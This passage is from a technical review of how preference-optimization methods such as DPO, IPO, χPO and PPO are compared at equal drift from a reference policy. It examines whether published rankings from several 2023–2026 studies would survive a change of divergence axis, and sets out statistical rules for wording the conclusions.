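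**Learning dynamics.** Results on the pool describe the outcome of perfect training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the best possible frontier of reward against KL from 10,000 responses per prompt, using a formula algebraically equivalent to KL on the pool. They compared it with trained policies on summarization and safety. Best-of-n came close to the estimated limit, but PPO and GRPO achieved only a fraction of the possible gain at every KL tested. Shortfalls of that size could easily hide or reverse a small difference between two regularizers on the pool.

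The pool check is therefore most useful for planning. If changing the axis reverses the order of the two frontiers on the pool, the experimenter knows in advance that the final report must treat the choice of axis as part of the result.

### The verdict

The wording of the conclusion should follow from the intervals on all the axes that the experimenter listed at the start.

| Result | Wording it permits | Wording it does not permit |
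|---|---|---|
| The same method wins on every axis, at every budget | "A earns more gold reward than B at equal drift, on all three measures we tested" | "A is better however drift is measured" |
| A method wins on some axes only | "A earns more gold reward at equal reverse KL, but B does at equal semantic distance" | "A is the better regularizer" |
| No interval excludes zero | "We could not separate A and B, and a lead of more than 0.09 for either is unlikely" | "A and B are equally good" |

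A method wins on an axis when the interval for the difference excludes zero. When the claim is that it wins on every axis, each test can use the usual 5 percent level without a correction. If the method does not really win on some axis, the claim requires a false positive on that axis, and the chance of that is at most 5 percent.

A win on some axes does need a correction, since any one of several tests could produce it by chance. Holm's method is suitable because it works even when the tests are related, as they are when every axis uses the same policies. With four tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on until one fails.

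If all four differences in the worked example passed this test, the verdict would be split. If reverse KL was the primary axis, the experimenter could lead with the KL method's win but should report the reversal in the same sentence. If one method won at 5 nats and the other at 10, the experimenter would also have to state the budget.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* shows how a second quality measure can complicate a finding of no separable difference. Its two algorithms had similar frontiers, but the judge, GPT-4o mini, preferred the new algorithm's responses at every penalty coefficient tested. Each win rate comes from only 32 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points around 50 percent, but the consistent preference suggests that the responses do differ in quality. However, the judge compared models with the same penalty coefficient, which may have drifted by different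 amounts, so the win rates don't establish which algorithm is better at equal drift.

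## Checking published comparisons against a change of axis

Most published comparisons plot one drift measure, and readers rarely have the trained policies needed to measure another. They can still use the reported results to judge whether a ranking is likely to depend on which measure is plotted.

Peak heights are the easiest check, since they are the same on every axis. A second drift measure recorded on the same policies also helps. If all the methods lie on one curve when the second measure is plotted against the first, changing the axis keeps their ranking the same. Changes such as plotting the square root or logarithm of KL need no check, because they bend the curves but leave the same method ahead at equal drift.

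Five studies from 2023 and 2024 show how much these checks can establish. Their results are early, and several used models that are small by current standards, such as GPT-2-large and Pythia. Newer comparisons have added to them.

### Six penalties at unequal drift

Wang and colleagues compared DPO with PPO under the same penalty, and they also compared the penalties with one another.

The paper's comparison with PPO trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. PPO optimized this reward directly, with the penalty in either the reward or the loss and four coefficients for each version. DPO used a single β of 0.1. The paper reports that DPO had the better frontier of reward against divergence.

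The caption of the frontier plot describes the horizontal axis only as divergence. If the axis shows the divergence that each method penalized, DPO and PPO runs with the same penalty are measured in the same unit and can be compared fairly. PPO trained on the true reward, so its shortfall against DPO would have to come from unfinished training, as in the original DPO experiment. If the axis shows reverse KL throughout, the same conclusion follows only for the pair that penalized reverse KL. Unfinished training could also leave PPO behind on other axes, but this is an inference.

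One version of the PPO baseline may also have penalized the wrong quantity. Wang and colleagues estimate each divergence with a formula that becomes k3 for reverse KL. In the version that puts the penalty in the loss, gradient descent minimizes this estimate. If the code differentiates it only through the probabilities of the sampled tokens, the gradient for a single token is that of forward KL. This is also an inference from the paper's description, not its code.

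A bigger problem with the comparison between penalties is that the paper describes no matching on drift. Wang and colleagues trained six versions of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on a dialogue dataset, one for each penalty. The six policies probably drifted by very different amounts because of the form of the loss.

With u for the ratio π/π_ref, the loss on a pair of responses is −log σ(β[f′(u_w) − f′(u_l)]). Suppose 70 percent of people prefer the first response. The loss is then lowest when

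β[f′(u_w) − f′(u_l)] = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847.

At β = 0.1, the difference between the two f′ values must be 8.47. If the preferred response keeps its probability, the rejected one must become less likely by a factor that depends on the penalty. The table lists this factor beside the reported results. The α-divergences range from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1.

| Penalty | Calculated fall in the rejected response's probability | Reported accuracy, percent | Reported entropy |
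|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon | 9,600-fold | 66.80 | 12.31 |
| Reverse KL | 4,800-fold | 67.19 | 12.25 |
| α = 0.3 | 68-fold | 59.77 | 12.85 |
| α = 0.5 | 27-fold | 61.72 | 12.90 |
| α = 0.7 | 16-fold | 57.42 | 12.98 |
| Forward KL | 9.5-fold | 54.30 | 13.01 |

The penalties that require larger changes had higher accuracy and less varied text, except that some neighboring rows are out of order. The calculation assumes all six runs used the same β, but any shared β gives the same order. The reported trade-off between accuracy and diversity could therefore be mostly a difference in drift. DPO with reverse KL and a larger β might match the accuracy and diversity of forward KL here, but only a sweep over β for each penalty could show whether it does.

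The top-ranked method also changes with the quality measure. When GPT-4 judged answers to the open-ended questions in MT-Bench, the Jensen–Shannon version beat the reverse-KL version.

### How chi-squared preference optimization changes the loss

Wang and colleagues' recipe cannot use chi-squared divergence by itself. The recipe computes the reward from the ratio u, which works only if every response keeps some probability. Under a chi-squared penalty, the best policy can give low-scoring responses zero probability, and u is then zero whatever their reward.

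Huang and colleagues get around this by penalizing chi-squared divergence and reverse KL together. With the halved chi-squared divergence, the combined penalty has

f(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u log u, so f′(u) = u + log u.

The logarithm goes to minus infinity as u approaches zero, so no response loses all its probability. The new loss is the same as DPO's except that u + log u replaces log u. Huang and colleagues call the method χPO.

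The added u matters most for responses that become more likely. In the example with a 70 percent preference and a β of 0.1, suppose the rejected response keeps its probability and the preferred one rises. DPO makes the preferred response about 4,800 times as likely, and χPO makes it 7.5 times as likely. If the preferred response keeps its probability and the rejected one falls, the methods are much closer. DPO then divides the rejected response's probability by about 4,800, and χPO divides it by 1,760.

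χPO therefore restrains the large increases that dominate chi-squared divergence, but does much less about the decreases that dominate forward KL. A forward-KL axis would probably be the least favorable one for it.

The main evidence for χPO is a theorem about gold reward that uses no drift budget. It concerns how much preference data a method needs before its policy nearly matches a chosen comparison policy. For χPO, that amount grows with the comparison policy's coverage coefficient, while for methods without this kind of caution it grows with the largest coverage coefficient of any policy the model could represent.

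In the three-response example, the coverage coefficient is 3.67 for the KL-regularized policy and 100 for a policy that always gives the rarest response. If the amount of data needed were exactly proportional to this coefficient, a method without the guarantee could need about 27 times as much data to compete with the KL-regularized policy.

This theorem compares gold rewards directly, so a change of axis can't overturn it. But it is a worst-case guarantee, so it doesn't imply that χPO achieves a higher gold reward than DPO at equal drift on a particular task.

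Huang and colleagues also compared the two methods on summarizing Reddit posts. Interpreting such a comparison requires knowing how the experimenter chose β. DPO with a β of 0.42 would raise the preferred response's probability by the same factor of 7.5 as χPO does at 0.1. At equal β, χPO could therefore win just because DPO's penalty was too weak. Higher gold reward at equal reverse KL would be more convincing, because χPO trains partly on chi-squared divergence.

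### A tie between loss functions

Tang and colleagues compared six losses in *Generalized Preference Optimization*. The losses had similar frontiers, but the best value of β varied with the shape of the loss.

Let ρ be the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. Each loss is a function of βρ, and training pushes βρ towards the value that minimizes the average loss. The table gives that value for three of the losses.

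| Share of people who prefer the response | Logistic loss (DPO) | Squared loss (IPO) | Hinge loss (SLiC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 70 percent | 0.85 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 90 percent | 2.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 99 percent | 4.60 | 0.98 | 1 |

The logistic loss has a target separation about twice that of the squared loss when people are divided, and almost five times as large when they nearly agree. If everyone agrees, the logistic loss keeps increasing the separation without limit. The hinge loss has a larger target than the logistic loss at 70 percent agreement and a smaller one at 90 percent. Which loss regularizes most at a given β therefore depends on how much people agreed in the dataset, so no single conversion factor for β can make the losses comparable.

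The tie will probably hold under a change of axis. The peak win rates were similar, and they don't depend on the axis. The paper also records a second drift measure on the same training runs, the squared difference of log-ratios described earlier. Most of the losses had similar curves of this measure against reverse KL, so switching between the two measures should move most of the frontiers together. The logistic loss showed slightly larger swings in KL than the others, and its frontier might shift a little.

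This inference is weakest for small β, where the two measures diverged. It also doesn't extend to a semantic distance, because two losses can have equal values on both measures and still change different aspects of the text.

In the same experiment, where the measures agreed best, reverse KL ranged from about 0.3 to 32 nats and the squared measure from about 0.03 to 3, so both rose by a factor of about 100. The paper describes the variation in KL as an order of magnitude more drastic. This is true in absolute terms, but absolute changes can mislead because the measures have different units.

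### Online and offline training

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, reported a much clearer winner. They used the squared loss for both offline and online training. The offline version learned from a fixed set of response pairs. The online version generated its own pairs during training, and a proxy preference model picked the better response in each.

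The set-up follows Gao and colleagues. An 11-billion-parameter preference model supplied the gold labels, and the policies and proxy models had 770 million parameters each. The proxy models learned from the same labeled pairs as the offline policies, so online training had no extra human data.

Quality was measured by win rate against a fixed policy trained directly on the gold preference model. At equal reverse KL, online training generally did better on all four datasets, which covered summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from a public chatbot arena.

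The peak win rates support the same conclusion, since online training had the higher peak on every dataset, by a clear margin on summarization and helpfulness and a smaller one on the other two. Win rates rose and then fell for both kinds of training, so the sweeps passed the peaks. The ranking by best achievable quality is therefore the same whichever drift measure is on the axis.

Unequal tuning does not undermine the result either. The online runs used a single set of hyperparameters, while the offline results pooled up to 18 combinations of learning rate, β and training length, so offline training lost despite having more chances to do well. Earlier work did tune the online settings extensively on summarization, where the gap was among the largest, but they were not tuned for helpfulness, where the gap was also large.

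With 2,048 test prompts, the standard error of each win rate is at most 1.1 percentage points, so sampling error in the prompts could not explain a large gap, though it could matter more for the two smaller gaps.

The lead at equal reverse KL is less certain than the peaks, partly because of how Tang and colleagues measured drift. They sampled one response to each of 256 prompts from the training set. If responses varied as much as in the film-review experiment described earlier, each drift estimate is uncertain by about 0.45 nats. The printed definition of KL also inverts the ratio, which would make every value negative. The intended measure is evidently reverse KL, since the average is over the trained policy's responses.

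A forward-KL axis would probably favor online training even more while win rates are still rising. During training, all policies assigned less and less probability to the preferred responses in the dataset, most clearly in the offline runs. Because the reference policy had learned from the responses in these datasets, this fall is a proxy for forward KL, but only a rough one, since the paper reports it by training step rather than at equal reverse KL.

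The result depends more on what the budget stands for. Tang and colleagues treat KL as an optimization budget and call it a unified way to compare algorithms. Gao and colleagues, whose set-up they borrowed, had concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. Comparing the peaks avoids this dispute, but it doesn't show how the methods compare when compute is the budget. Online training needs compute to sample responses and train an extra model, and Tang and colleagues deliberately did not match the two methods on compute.

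They also checked whether online training won only because it saw a wider range of responses. They saved all the pairs that an online run had generated and trained offline policies on the same pairs in shuffled order. These policies did little better than ordinary offline policies on three datasets, and came close to online training only on the chatbot-arena conversations. Data coverage alone therefore doesn't explain the gap.

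### DPO, IPO and SLiC on two axes

Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 study comes closest to testing the axis itself, because it shows the same trained policies against both directions of KL. The policies were trained with DPO, IPO and SLiC on 92,000 pairs of summaries, and quality was measured by GPT-4's preference between their summaries and the ones in the dataset.

Win rates rose and then fell against an approximation of forward KL, as they did against reverse KL in the results described earlier. The finding that these methods overoptimize therefore holds on both axes. This does not establish that the methods keep the same ranking, since the win rates of two methods could rise and fall on both axes while the methods still swap places.

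The forward-KL axis is also approximate. Rafailov and colleagues averaged log π_ref − log π over the preferred responses in held-out data. This average equals forward KL if those responses are typical of the reference policy's outputs, and they argue that this is roughly true because the reference policy had already been trained on such responses.

The approximation can be badly wrong. In the three-response example, the KL-regularized policy has a forward KL of 0.292. If the preferred responses in the data were all B, the approximation would give −1.14, even though KL can't be negative. In the experiments, the values were positive because training lowered the probability of the preferred responses on average.

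The paper reports similar performance for DPO and SLiC and describes IPO as less prone to overoptimization. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, showed little or no decline with IPO. But IPO also reached lower KL at the same β, as expected from the table of loss minima. A method whose runs stop at lower drift will show less of the decline even if its frontier is the same as that of the other methods.

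Two observations would distinguish between these explanations. If IPO's win rate stayed high at drifts where DPO's had already fallen, IPO would have the better frontier on that axis. If IPO also had a higher peak, its advantage would hold on every axis. The evaluation used 256 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of up to 3.1 percentage points, which would make it hard to detect small differences between the three losses.

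Model sizes are also hard to compare on this plot because each size started from its own reference policy, so a KL of 10 nats is measured from a different starting point for each model. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL than the larger ones at the same β and had lower win rates. However, a higher curve for a larger model may mean only that it started out better.

The study also contains a case where the ranking depends on both the budget and the quality measure. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with ordinary DPO and with a version that penalizes long responses. The penalized version had higher win rates when they were corrected for length, but ordinary DPO did better at low KL without the correction.

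Length may affect the drift axis too. In responses sampled from each policy, a linear fit on response length explained more of the variation in log(π/π_ref), whose average is reverse KL, for smaller models and under tighter KL budgets. At the low-drift end of a frontier, reverse KL may therefore partly measure a change in length. A semantic distance could give that change more or less weight, depending on the embedding, and so rank the methods differently there.

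### When low drift is the claim

IPO's lower KL at the same β is an achievement only if the budget represents something worth preserving and other methods cannot reach the same drift and quality with a different β.

An example from Rafailov and colleagues shows that a low training loss does not guarantee low drift either. Suppose a prompt has three responses, and the dataset has one person who prefers the first to the second and another who prefers the second to the first. If the reference policy gives all three equal probability, every policy that keeps the first two equally likely minimizes DPO's loss. The reference policy is one of these, with zero drift. Another has probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, which is a drift of 0.70 nats, and it strongly favors a response that nobody rated. The policy that training produces depends on the optimizer and the stopping time.

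Wang and colleagues give a reason to value low divergence for its own sake. They prove that fine-tuning can raise a model's calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, by at most

2 · E_x[ √(2·KL) ],

where the average is over prompts. If KL is small enough, a well-calibrated reference policy must stay well calibrated.

The bound is informative only for drifts below 0.125 nats. At that point it reaches 1, the largest possible calibration error, so it rules out nothing at the 5 or 10 nats that are common for whole responses. In experiments with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, calibration error grew during training, and a larger β limited the growth. This supports staying close to the reference policy under a given penalty. It gives no reason to prefer one divergence as the common axis, because it does not show that two methods at the same divergence are equally well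 calibrated.

### Comparisons since 2024

More recent work has mainly shown how much training matters. In the 2026 study by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, described earlier, best-of-n came much closer than PPO and GRPO to the best possible reward at a given reverse KL. A calculation suggests that this ranking would also hold on a chi-squared axis.

The calculation uses the density n·tⁿ⁻¹ of the highest of n random points, as in the earlier derivation of best-of-n's reverse KL. If every single response is rare, the average of π/π_ref under best-of-n is

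∫ (n·tⁿ⁻¹)² dt = n²/(2n − 1),

and chi-squared divergence is 1 less than that. At n = 1,000, best-of-n has a reverse KL of 5.91 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 499. The smallest chi-squared divergence that any policy can have at that reverse KL is 367, so best-of-n is close to the minimum.

A policy with normally distributed log-ratios and the same reverse KL would have a chi-squared divergence of about 136,000. If PPO and GRPO policies resemble this one, changing from reverse KL to chi-squared moves them much farther to the right than it moves best-of-n, which widens best-of-n's lead. The same reasoning applies to Gao and colleagues' older finding that best-of-n needs less KL than PPO. This remains an inference because it depends on how the trained policies' log-ratios are distributed.

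In a 2026 experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, reference resets won on an axis that favored the other method. But we can't tell from the experiment how the two sets of runs would compare on chi-squared divergence or a semantic distance.

In other recent rankings, the experimenters did not match methods on a shared drift measure, so a change of axis is not yet the main worry. These rankings include the frontier for Dual-regularized Advantage Regression, the Wasserstein penalty's wins over KL, and the comparison of penalties in *Correlated Proxies*.

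### Verdicts

None of the five studies from 2023 and 2024 plots the same trained models on all three kinds of axis: reverse KL, each method's own divergence, and a distance between outputs. The verdicts in the table are therefore inferences, except where they rest on peak heights or a second axis that the study reports.

| Study | Axis | Reported winner | Other axes reported | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
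| Wang and colleagues, DPO and PPO | "Divergence", not specified in the caption | DPO | Entropy, for the DPO versions | The gap probably comes from training, so it may survive |
| Wang and colleagues, six penalties | None, no drift matching described | Reverse KL on accuracy, forward KL on diversity | None | Not a ranking at equal drift, and unequal drift could explain it |
| Huang and colleagues, theorem | None, the result concerns gold reward directly | χPO | Not applicable | No axis can overturn it, but it gives no ranking at equal drift |
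| Tang and colleagues, six losses | Reverse KL | None, similar frontiers | Squared log-ratios on the dataset, compared with KL | The tie in peak height holds on any axis, and the tie between frontiers probably survives a change to the squared measure |
| Tang and colleagues, online and offline | Reverse KL | Online | Preferred responses' log-probability, by training step | The higher peaks hold on any axis, while the lead at equal drift is confirmed only for reverse KL |
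| Rafailov and colleagues, DPO, IPO and SLiC | Reverse KL | IPO, as less prone to overoptimization | Approximate forward KL | The rise and fall appears on both axes, but IPO's advantage may come from lower drift at equal β |
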